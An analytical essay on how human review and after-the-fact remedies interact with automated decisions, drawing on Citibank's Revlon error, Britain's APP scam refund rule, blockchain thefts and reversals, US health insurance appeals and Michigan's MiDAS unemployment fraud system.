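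The federal appeals court ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2d Cir. 2022) explains how Citibank mistakenly sent out the principal of Revlon's loan. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. The software would send the principal out unless staff entered the internal account in three separate fields, and they entered it in only one.

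Citibank required three people to handle such a payment: one to enter it, another to check it and a senior manager to approve it. All three believed one field was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. The checker clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave.

Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors should let only 4% through if they err independently. These two shared the misunderstanding that caused the error, so they had almost no chance of catching it. Reviewers can make correlated errors just as software can, so adding a fourth person with the same training might not have helped.

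The checker himself found the error the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits. This supports the argument by Patil and colleagues that judging a result is often easier than judging a proposed action. They also assume that somebody can undo the action, but Citibank could only ask for its money back.

Managers for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten firms, managing money for 126 other lenders, kept about $500 million. Revlon was in such trouble that the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the debt those 126 lenders held was worth perhaps $100 million to $150 million. Returning the money would have cost them at least $350 million. When a refund depends on the recipient's goodwill, it is least likely when the recipient has the most to gain by refusing.

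In February 2021 a trial judge let the ten firms' clients keep the money, according to Choate (2022). He relied on a New York rule that can protect a creditor who is repaid a real debt by mistake and has no notice of the mistake. In September 2022 the appeals court set that decision aside. The loan wasn't due yet, and the court held that the firms had notice of the mistake. None of them had asked Citibank or Revlon about the payment.

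The appeal court's ruling came more than two years after the transfer and three months after Revlon filed for bankruptcy. It was still useful to Citibank because the trial judge had promptly frozen the disputed money. Citibank also knew exactly who had the money, which fraud victims usually don't.

Citibank had people review payments that it couldn't reliably reverse. This fits the weak claim, that recourse widens the range of decisions firms automate, but the size of the payment would have justified human review anyway. The reviewers didn't prevent the loss. A short delay before the money left, with a report showing the total, would probably have been more useful than a third person's approval.

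### Britain adds a refund

Faster Payments, which opened in 2008, moves money between British bank accounts almost instantly. Banks already had to refund payments that customers hadn't authorized, but they had no general duty to refund victims of authorized push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending the money. A caller might pretend to work for the customer's bank and tell her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She passes every security check because she is the customer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, puts consumers' losses to these scams at £460 million in 2023.

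Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code, which covered about 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. In 2023 its members repaid 68% of the money their customers lost, while most other firms repaid 17%. Even among the 14 largest banking groups, the highest and lowest refund rates differed by 61 percentage points before the mandatory rule (Payment Expert, 2026).

The mandatory rule took effect on 7 October 2024. The sending bank must normally repay an eligible victim within five business days, up to £85,000 a claim, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost. According to The Paypers, the regulator first proposed a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected. Banks may deduct up to £100, and they may refuse customers who ignored warnings or were otherwise careless, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule excludes international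 payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and ordinary disputes about goods.

The biggest change was splitting the cost of refunds between the victim's bank and the receiving bank. The receiving bank, which holds the thief's account, can often see warning signs that the victim's bank can't, such as a new account that forwards every deposit within minutes. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before, so the split gave them a reason to look for these signs.

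The payments themselves stayed final. In the first year, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so most refunds are compensation from the two banks.

### Whether there was less fraud

Frontier found that the value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
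|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of all scam losses repaid | 54% | 65% |
| International scam losses | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Scam payments to crypto exchanges | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |

The rule probably caused some of the fall, but nobody can say how much, because it applied to every bank at once and left Frontier with no comparison group. Frontier's best evidence is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by 23% at most. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to do better afterwards. But interviews support Frontier's reading. One firm outside the voluntary code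 described a review led by its chief executive, with new detection software and holds on risky payments, and called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment".

The figures also leave out scams that victims took more than six months to report. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, so it is too early to know whether the rule reduced them.

Some fraud has moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, that rise would cancel more than half of the £73 million gain. The rise in crypto scams is harder to interpret because it began before the rule and because Frontier's main total already includes many of those scams.

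### Who paid, and whether customers grew careless

The banks' total refund bill didn't change, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. But they spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention, claims and compliance. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The result falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain after adding an estimate for scams that victims hadn't yet reported and attributing the whole rise in international fraud to the rule. Frontier still thinks the rule was worthwhile, because scams would probably have grown without it and victims suffer distress as well as losses. That is plausible, but the case for the rule then depends on benefits that Frontier couldn't measure.

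The regulator reports a much higher repayment rate. By the end of March 2026, banks had repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims they judged eligible (PSR, 2026). About 31% of the 438,300 claims that customers made did not qualify. Frontier's 65% is a share of all confirmed scam losses, so it includes people whom the rule doesn't help. Individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record claims differently.

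Economists would expect some customers to take less care once somebody else covers their losses. The PSR sees no sign that customers have become significantly less cautious, and banks refused about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. But the low refusal rate is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier that they find carelessness hard to establish even when they suspect it. One firm refused more than a quarter of its claims on this ground and others refused none, probably more because the firms differ than because their customers do. A better reason to doubt that the rule made people careless is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about it. If more of them learn of it, they could become less careful.

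False claims seem rare too. Banks rejected 0.2% of claims because the customer had made up the scam, though a few banks suspected more false claims than they could prove.

### Refunds brought some reviewers back

Banks responded to the rule mainly with better software. Many also added warnings, held risky payments or set up specialist teams to talk to customers in the middle of a scam, which the industry calls "breaking the spell". The extra steps mainly affected payments to crypto exchanges, international payments, suspected criminals' accounts and customers who might be vulnerable. They don't seem to have put people off Faster Payments, since its use kept growing.

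The cost rule explains why banks did not review everything. Scams now take about £116 of every £1 million. If they were spread evenly over payments of all sizes, a £2 check that catches 80% of them would be worthwhile for the two banks together only on payments above about £21,600. The sending bank bears half the loss, so its threshold is about £43,100. But if software identifies a £5,000 payment as 50 times riskier than average, the expected loss is £29, of which the sending bank bears £14.50. A check would save that bank £11.60 on average, which could pay for a short phone call.

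For 16 years before the refund rule, British banks sent instant payments without checking each one, while many scam victims had no right to a refund. This is strong evidence against the claim that firms drop human review only when they have recourse. Defenders of the claim can point out that customers could already recover unauthorized payments and that scams were a tiny share of the total, but neither fact helped a customer whom a fraudster had persuaded to send her savings. Banks could leave her payment unchecked because she bore the loss. Once banks bore part of such losses, some began having staff contact customers like her.

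The PSR is reviewing the rule and plans a formal consultation in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). Some people who spoke to Frontier want online platforms and telephone companies to share the cost, because many scams start on their services. By Calabresi's reasoning, they should if they can stop scams more cheaply than banks can. A platform that removes a fraudulent advertisement protects everyone who would have seen it, whereas a bank has to persuade its customers one at a time.

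## Blockchains: automated settlement without an undo

Blockchain payments are final, as payments remained under Britain's refund rule, but there are no banks to cover the refunds. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep synchronized, so that no single company can alter it. People have used blockchains to pay each other since 2009, and later to trade and lend. Software settles every transaction, with no chargebacks or trade busts, which makes blockchains the closest we have to an experiment in automation without recourse.

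### How a payment becomes final

The owner of bitcoins spends them by signing a message with a private key, a number only the owner should know. Computers called miners gather these messages into blocks and compete to add the next block to the chain by solving a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing power. They add one about every ten minutes. Each block contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a buyer who wants to erase a payment has to redo its block and every later one, faster than the other miners extend the chain.

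If a dishonest miner controls a share *q* of the computing power, with *q* below half, and is *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*z*. Nakamoto's white paper also allows for blocks that the miner may have prepared in secret. With those included, a miner with 10% of the computing power has about a 20% chance of erasing a payment once one further block has followed it, and a 0.02% chance once six have, which takes about an hour. With 30%, the chance is still about 4% after ten blocks. Bitcoin therefore has no exact moment of finality, and a café can hand over a coffee at once but a car dealer should wait, because more money is at risk.

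Payments on Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, do become final at a definite point. Under the design it adopted in 2022, people called validators deposit ether, its currency, and vote on the order of transactions. A group of blocks becomes final after validators holding two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it and for the next group, normally within about a quarter of an hour. Two conflicting versions could become final only if validators holding at least a third of the deposits backed both, and the software destroys the deposits of validators who do that. If validators had deposited $60 billion, reversing a final payment would cost the attackers at least $20 billion.

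A blockchain's rules protect a payment from a minority of the people who run its computers, but they can't stop a majority from agreeing to install different software.

### Lending without a loan officer

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. Anyone can send it an instruction, and every computer in the network runs the program and reaches the same result. Suppose a customer deposits $1,500 of ether in a lending contract and borrows $1,000. If the ether's value falls below $1,250, the contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and take some of the ether at a discount. Nobody assesses the borrower or approves the sale, so it goes ahead even if the price data the contract relies on is wrong.

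Smart contracts have one kind of undo. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, describes "atomic" transactions, in which the ledger returns to its earlier state if any step fails. This prevents half-finished exchanges, but it does not help when a transaction finishes correctly and turns out to be a mistake, the problem Korth and colleagues described in databases.

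Blockchains are an imperfect experiment. Their users chose them, and someone hoping to multiply her savings may accept risks that she wouldn't accept in the account that receives her salary. Much of the activity is speculation, so its size is weak evidence of whether people want final settlement for rent or groceries. The recorded losses are mostly thefts by people who looked for a weakness, while accidental losses, such as $200 sent to a mistyped address, are rarely counted. Many people also hold their coins through an exchange, a company that can refund customers from its own money.

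### When people reversed the machine

The first reversal undid a transaction from 15 August 2010, in which somebody used a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins in a currency limited to 21 million. The software added up the amounts in each transaction to check that nobody spent more than they had. The amounts in this one were so large that their total exceeded the biggest number the program could store and wrapped around to a value that passed the check. Nakamoto released a correction within hours, and by the next day miners using it had built a longer chain without the false coins. Few people used Bitcoin at the time, so discarding part of its history did little harm.

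Ethereum faced a harder choice in 2016, after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. The contract paid out each withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance, so the thief's program could keep requesting withdrawals before the first one finished, and each was paid against the unchanged balance. Travers Smith puts the theft at about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund's capital, then worth $50 million to $60 million.

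The fund's own rules kept the ether in place for several weeks, and in July most of the network installed software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The change did not reverse other payments. People who objected kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, which has never had as large a following.

In May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, by exploiting a faulty check for oversized numbers, similar to Bitcoin's bug 15 years earlier. The thief moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators froze the other $162 million or so by refusing to process transactions from the thief's addresses, then voted to move it back without the thief's key.

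In April 2026 thieves attacked Kelp DAO, which issues tokens that represent ether its customers have locked up. Customers could move these tokens between blockchains, and a single verifier confirmed each move. According to Travers Smith, the thieves got that verifier to approve a false message and collected 116,500 unbacked tokens, nominally worth $292 million. They deposited the tokens with Aave and other lending contracts and borrowed about $236 million of real ether without any person approving the loans.

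About $71 million of the ether went to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has a Security Council of twelve people, any nine of whom can change its core software immediately. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council took the ether back. In one indivisible transaction, the council added a function that could send instructions as though they came from any address, used it to transfer the ether out of the thief's address, and restored the original software. Arbitrum's token holders would later vote to decide where the ether went.

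### When nobody did

In November 2017 a user took control of shared code that hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity relied on, and deleted it, apparently by accident. The wallets held more than 500,000 ether, then worth over $150 million, which nobody could move after the deletion. This was the easiest case for a reversal, because the owners were known, no thief had the money, and no innocent buyer would have had to give anything up. A 2018 proposal to restore the code still failed, partly because opponents feared that it would split the blockchain a second time and make rescues a habit.

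On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion of ether from Bybit, an exchange. Bybit required several people to sign transfers from the wallet that held its reserves. The thieves had altered the website the signers used, so the signers' screens showed a routine transfer while their signatures gave the thieves control of the wallet. Like Citibank's three reviewers, the signers shared one source of error. Some people asked Ethereum's developers to reverse the theft, but the developers declined because the thieves had begun to scatter the ether and thousands of later transactions would have depended on it. Bybit borrowed and bought ether to replace its losses.

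A much larger theft followed on 29 October 2026 at Binance, the biggest exchange. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reports that the hackers manipulated the system that approved transactions, which let them bypass the normal controls. Most of the money was gone in about 20 minutes. Analysts blamed North Korea.

Token issuers and Arbitrum's council then froze about $2.7 billion, according to a post by TRM Labs, which traces blockchain payments, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. The thieves "raced the freezes" by exchanging some tokens and borrowing ether against others on Aave, and ended up with about $2.4 billion of ether and bitcoin that no issuer could freeze. Again, the lending software paid out without a person reviewing the loan.

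| Case | Amount at stake | Frozen or reversed | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin bug, 2010 | 184 billion false bitcoins | All | Most miners |
| The DAO, 2016 | $50–60 million | All | Most of the Ethereum network |
| Parity, 2017 | Over $150 million | None | Nobody |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | A few per cent | Exchanges and token issuers |
| Cetus, May 2025 | About $223 million | About 73% | Sui's validators |
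| Kelp, April 2026 | $292 million | About 24% | Arbitrum's council |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | 42–48% | Token issuers, Arbitrum's council |

Except in the Parity case, how much victims recovered depended less on the merit of their claims than on whether the money stayed in one place and someone had the power to act.

### What grew up in place of an undo

The most important substitute for an undo is the stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address from moving their tokens. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* contrasts this with bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer and cannot be frozen in a private wallet. AI agents that pay in these stablecoins will therefore use money that a company can freeze.

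Freezing stolen tokens does not return them to their owners. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports Tether's figures of more than $7 billion frozen in total and about $1.2 billion returned to owners and law enforcement by issuing new tokens. Some of the remaining money belongs to sanctioned parties who should not get it back, so the difference doesn't measure how many victims are still waiting. Tether says that it acted within 30 minutes of the Binance theft and that the thieves could not move the tokens it froze. But most of the theft took 20 minutes, and the thieves had spent some tokens before the freeze. A freeze also applies to a whole address, so once a thief has deposited tokens in a lending contract, blocking the contract's address would trap the money of everyone else who uses it.

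Other substitutes for reversal take effect before a loss. Many contracts impose a delay between the approval of a change and its effect, which gives users time to withdraw. Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had no such delay in April 2026. Travers Smith reports that the attackers spent months posing as a trading firm and met Drift's staff at conferences before they obtained signed approvals from the people who controlled its software. They then listed a worthless token as security for loans and withdrew about $285 million in twelve minutes. A one-day delay would have given someone a chance to question the listing.

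Delays also slow repairs. In a reply to Arbitrum's notice, Robby Greenfield pointed out that Aave's voters could not change its settings fast enough during the Kelp crisis, while Arbitrum's council acted within hours.

Code audits are the nearest equivalent to the second technician whose review might have saved Knight Capital. If a contract holds $300 million and an audit reduces the chance of losing it all by 0.1 percentage points, the audit is worth $300,000, and nobody has to check individual transactions. But several audits missed the fault that emptied Cetus. *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (The National, 2026) cites the security firm CertiK as saying that the largest breaches of 2026 came from stolen credentials and devices rather than bugs in contracts. A code audit wouldn't have found those problems.

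Users can also buy cover. Members of Nexus Mutual, which began in 2019, put ether into a common pool, pay premiums for cover against failures of particular contracts, and help decide claims. The main difficulty with pooling is correlated errors. The Kelp thieves used the same false tokens at Aave, Compound and Euler, and the Drift theft affected more than 20 other services on Solana. A mutual covering all of these services would have received their claims together.

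Large losses have instead led to fundraising afterwards. By the end of April more than a dozen businesses and some wealthy individuals had promised over $300 million to repair the damage from Kelp, slightly more than the thieves took. Drift's users got a weaker promise, in the form of tokens representing a claim on a recovery pool linked to future revenue, to which Tether committed $127.5 million. Binance said it would cover its whole loss, mostly with company money, since its dedicated reserve held only about $1 billion. None of these victims could have relied on being repaid. Customers of Mt. Gox, a Japanese exchange that collapsed in 2014, waited a decade for repayments to begin.

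### A token that can be taken back

Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, proposed adding reversal to the tokens themselves, both interchangeable tokens and one-of-a-kind tokens such as digital artworks. To show the need, they cite thefts and an accident in May 2022, when members of the Juno blockchain approved a $36 million transfer to an address that contained a typing error.

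Under the proposal, a payment stays reversible for a fixed period, say four days.

1. The victim asks for a freeze, presents evidence and puts down a deposit, which she loses if the judges turn her down.
2. A group of judges decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens.
3. Both sides present evidence at a trial, which may take weeks or months.
4. The judges either return the tokens to the victim or release them to whoever holds them.

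The deposit discourages false claims, which card networks struggle to do, but it also discourages small honest ones. If the deposit is $100 and the victim has an 80% chance of persuading the judges, a claim is worth making only if it is for more than $25, before counting her time.

By the time the judges act, the thief may have moved the money, so the software has to trace it. Suppose a thief steals $1,000, sends $250 to each of two other accounts and keeps the rest. The software would freeze $500 in the thief's account and $250 in each of the others. It would not freeze payments that those accounts had made before the stolen money reached them. The software also enforces the deadline for reversals, so even corrupt judges can't reverse an old payment.

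If one of those accounts belongs to a shopkeeper who sold the thief a bicycle, she stands to lose $250. An honest buyer of a stolen artwork would also lose it, a rule Wang and colleagues say is consistent with the law in many countries. Stock exchanges face the same problem. Wang and colleagues' solution is to let recipients protect themselves by waiting. Each account shows its reversible and settled tokens separately, so the shopkeeper can keep the bicycle until the four days are up. A bicycle shop can do this fairly easily, but a café can't hold a coffee for four days, so it would have to accept the risk or refuse recent tokens.

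Exchanges would face the same delay when someone wants to swap reversible tokens for ordinary ones. Two reversible tokens can be swapped immediately, because if judges take one back, the party who loses it can ask for the return of the token they gave up. Wang and colleagues conclude that "reversibility is viral", since a few popular reversible tokens would give other issuers a reason to follow. A later paper, *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023), explores markets in which impatient holders could pay to exchange their tokens for settled ones. If judges later reversed one such payment in 1,000, a dealer would need to charge at least ten cents per $100 to break even. The fees from recipients in a hurry would then help pay for victims' refunds, much as card fees do.

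In April 2025 the stablecoin issuer Circle published a design in which a contract holds a payment while an arbiter settles any dispute. The arbiter can only release the money to the seller or refund the buyer. Holding the money first avoids having to pursue it through other people's accounts, and is close to the escrow that Nakamoto recommended to buyers in 2008. In September Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, said the company was considering whether some fraudulent payments could be reversible, but still wanted settlement to be final.

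### Comparing the losses with card fraud

Estimates of how much thieves took from blockchain users in 2025 range from $2.9 billion (TRM Labs, according to The Korea Times) to $3.4 billion (the tracing company Chainalysis, according to The National) and $4.04 billion (Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025*, 2026). The Bybit theft accounts for more than a third of each total. In 2026, thieves had taken roughly $2.5 billion before the Binance theft, which more than tripled the total. Wang and colleagues quote $14 billion for 2021, but this matches Chainalysis's estimate of everything that criminals' addresses received that year, including the proceeds of scams.

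The usual industry estimate for card fraud is six or seven cents per $100 spent. For $3.4 billion of thefts to match that rate, people would have had to make about $5 trillion of payments on blockchains in 2025. Nobody can say whether they did, because the very large totals for all transfers include exchanges moving coins between their own wallets and programs trading with each other.

The losses also differ in kind, since card fraud consists of many wrong payments, while the Bybit and Binance thefts were closer to bank robberies. Card fraud figures generally exclude people whom a fraudster persuaded to pay, as do figures for exchange thefts, although scams are a large part of what ordinary crypto users lose. A fair comparison would need the share of genuine purchases that went wrong on each system and how much of that money the buyers recovered, but no such figure exists for blockchains.

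### The power to reverse is a power to censor

Defenders of finality say that a group able to take money back from a thief can take it from anyone. The Arbitrum case supports them. The function the council added could impersonate any address, and only the council's judgement limited it to the thief's. On Arbitrum's forum, several people who welcomed the rescue asked when the council would use the power again and complained that it had published no criteria.

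The rescue also attracted other claimants. On 1 May 2026 lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice over the Kelp ether. They argued that if North Korean hackers had stolen it, it was North Korean property and their clients could collect it. According to The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move USD71M in recovered Kelp ETH*, the court let the token holders' vote proceed without deciding who would finally get the money. There was little point in suing over the ether until nine people could move it. Travers Smith adds that a council might trace stolen money to the wrong address and take it from an innocent person, who could then have a claim against the council.

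Procedure reduces these dangers, but it takes time. Arbitrum's council froze some of the Binance money on the day of the theft. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that voting on its return was to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, and that the return was also subject to legal conditions. Even without setbacks, Binance would wait almost eight weeks. Binance had also gone to court in Abu Dhabi, where it says it obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. A court order binds exchanges and people who obey courts, but the thieves may ignore it.

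Defenders of irreversibility are right that the power to undo transactions is dangerous, but most users don't seem to share their priorities. They stayed with the version of Ethereum that had reversed a theft, and many keep their dollars in tokens that a company can freeze. Some may not have known about these powers, and Travers Smith suspects that Arbitrum's users were surprised.

### Automation without a remedy

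The strong claim, that firms remove human review only when they have recourse, implies that nobody would let software make large, error-prone decisions that can't be repaired. Lending contracts have made such decisions for years. Their users had no right to a refund, and the loans to the Kelp thieves alone came to $236 million. One could object that these users were speculators who knew the risks, and that richer parties often compensated them. The first objection makes the contracts weaker evidence about ordinary bank customers. The second is less convincing, because the users deposited their money before anyone had promised to help.

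Blockchains don't show that prevention is enough either, since people have added freezes, councils, shared reserves and relief funds rather than leave final payments alone. They mostly added these remedies after losses, as in stock trading.

There is better, though incomplete, evidence for the weak claim that recourse widens the range of decisions firms automate. Exchanges let software send small withdrawals from internet-connected wallets but require people to sign transfers from their reserves. Reserve transfers are also much larger, though, and their size alone would justify a reviewer under the cost rule. Comparing stablecoins with bitcoin would be a cleaner test, because an issuer can freeze stolen stablecoins but nobody can freeze stolen bitcoin. If recourse matters, an exchange should let software send larger withdrawals in stablecoins than in bitcoin at the same value and risk. Exchanges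 rarely publish these limits, so outsiders can't yet check whether they do.

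## Insurance claims, welfare debts and advertising: who obtains the remedy

Victims of a blockchain theft depend on finding someone who can return the money. Health insurers, welfare agencies and sellers of advertising can always correct their own errors by paying. Whether victims of those errors get anything usually depends on who has to start the process.

Suppose a fault in an insurer's software rejects 1,000 valid claims of $200 each, all from different patients. If every patient has to appeal and only 10 do so successfully, the insurer pays $2,000 and keeps $198,000. If the insurer instead reruns all the claims through corrected software, it pays the full $200,000 and no patient has to do anything. The patients may have the same legal right to the money in both cases.

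### Appealing a refused health claim

Americans with private health insurance can usually challenge a refusal in two stages. The first is an internal appeal, in which the insurer has someone who had no part in the original decision reconsider it. The patient generally has 180 days to file. The insurer must answer within 60 days if she has already had the treatment, 30 days if she hasn't, and 72 hours if the case is urgent. If the insurer stands by its refusal, she generally has four months to ask for an external review. An independent reviewer decides, normally within 45 days, and the insurer has to accept the result. External review mainly covers disputes about medical judgement, so a patient whose policy excludes a treatment usually can't use it.

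*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts refused claims in plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts requests for prior authorization (the insurer's approval before treatment) in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people.

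| 2024 | Marketplace claims (in-network) | Medicare Advantage prior authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 451 million | 52.8 million |
| Denied | 85 million (19%) | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 34–37% | 80.7% |

The figure for Marketplace appeals is a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, while its published counts give 63%. External review is rarer than an appeal to the insurer. Marketplace patients took at least 5,881 denials to an outside reviewer, or about one in 14,500.

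Insurers have since published their first prior authorization figures under a new federal rule. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures for the largest companies. In Medicare Advantage, these companies denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. In Marketplace plans, the figures were 18% and 43%. The rule doesn't require insurers to report how many people appealed. The figures also leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that appeals have become less successful.

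Many patients don't know that they can appeal to someone outside their insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of Marketplace customers believed they had a legal right to do so. Others may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. With a 35% chance of success, appealing a $150 denial is worth about $52, so a patient who spends three hours on forms and calls earns about $17.50 an hour on average.

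The low appeal rate makes the system look somewhat worse than it is. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for Marketplace denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. If a doctor submits a new claim instead of correcting a denied one, the original denial stays in the data even if the insurer pays the new claim. The figures also combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so they can't show how accurate the software is.

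### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal ten of them, and eight appeals succeed. The 80% success rate covers only the appealed denials. If one in ten of the other 990 were wrong, 99 errors would go uncorrected. Adding the eight that the insurer corrected gives 107 wrong denials, an error rate of 10.7%.

| Share of the 990 that were wrong | Errors left standing | Share of all errors that appeals corrected |
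|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 99 | 7% |
| 80% | 792 | 1% |

An 80% success rate on appeal is compatible with every row of the table. In 2023, families sued UnitedHealth Group over software that predicted how long patients would need nursing care. They allege that the software was wrong 90% of the time, a figure they base on denials that patients appealed successfully. In the same complaint, they say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

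Doctors usually appeal the denials they expect to win, which makes the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate among all denials. Some appeals succeed because the doctor supplies a document that was missing the first time, so the original refusal may have been correct on the information the insurer had. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, however good their cases are.

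Appeal rules also affect who obtains a remedy. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this makes insurers review first appeals more carefully, which may be why so many succeed.

A better way to find the error rate is to re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general did this in a 2022 study of requests from 2019 and found that 13% of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have been wrong. Appeals overturned about 380,000. If all of those were errors, about 150,000 wrong denials were never overturned. The number was higher if many of the overturned denials were only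 missing paperwork. Medicare Advantage appeals may therefore correct a substantial share of the errors, but nobody could safely say the same of Marketplace appeals.

Few insurers have a financial reason to look for the rest. If an insurer wrongly denies a $1,000 claim and there's a 1% chance of a successful appeal, it pays $10 on average instead of $1,000. Under the cost rule, the insurer would lose money by paying someone to catch the error. Federal rules that make insurers spend at least 80% of premiums on care, or refund the difference, weaken this incentive but don't reverse it.

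### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect dishonest benefit claims, decide the cases and collect the money. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, employers reported wages by the quarter, and if an employer didn't say in which weeks a worker had earned them, the software spread the total evenly over all 13 weeks.

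Suppose a woman earned $780 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Spreading her $3,900 evenly over all 13 weeks made it look as though she had earned $300 in each week she claimed.

The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question came with a list of answers. If she ticked "I needed the money", the software found intentional fraud, even if she had denied giving false information. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found fraud by default. She then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that sum and interest of 1% a month. She had 30 days to appeal to a judge, after which the agency could take her tax refund and then part of her wages.

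Many people never had a fair chance to reply. The software searched claims from the previous six years, so it often accused people who no longer received benefits and had no reason to check their online accounts. The emails telling them to check didn't mention fraud. When the post office returned letters, the agency kept using the same addresses. The accused got two notices that had the same title, often had different case numbers, and didn't refer to each other. In another ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms didn't adequately inform people of the accusation.

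Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty because she hadn't answered her questionnaire. An examiner had opened her file, so the case was not fully automated. Someone had checked her online account 22 times while the questionnaire was there. It was still wrong to treat her silence as proof of intent, but notice was not the only problem.

Michigan later had its staff re-examine fraud findings that nobody had appealed, which insurers rarely do. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

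| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, not appealed | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator, not appealed | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | Not part of the review |

About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud therefore stood until the review. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the errors. The widely quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

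In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. A careful reviewer would have asked many of these people to repay something, without the penalty. It's also hard to say how much the investigators helped, because the cases they received may have been different to begin with, and staff who made fraud findings often applied the same fixed rules as the software. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of the findings were potentially automatic, far below the share in its 2017 figures. Findings that involved a person were still wrong 44% of the time.

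Michigan's judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in a separate 12-month period ending in September 2016. Those cases covered more than fraud, but using 41% as the error rate for computer-made fraud findings would have understated the true rate by half. Success rates on appeal can understate errors as well as overstate them.

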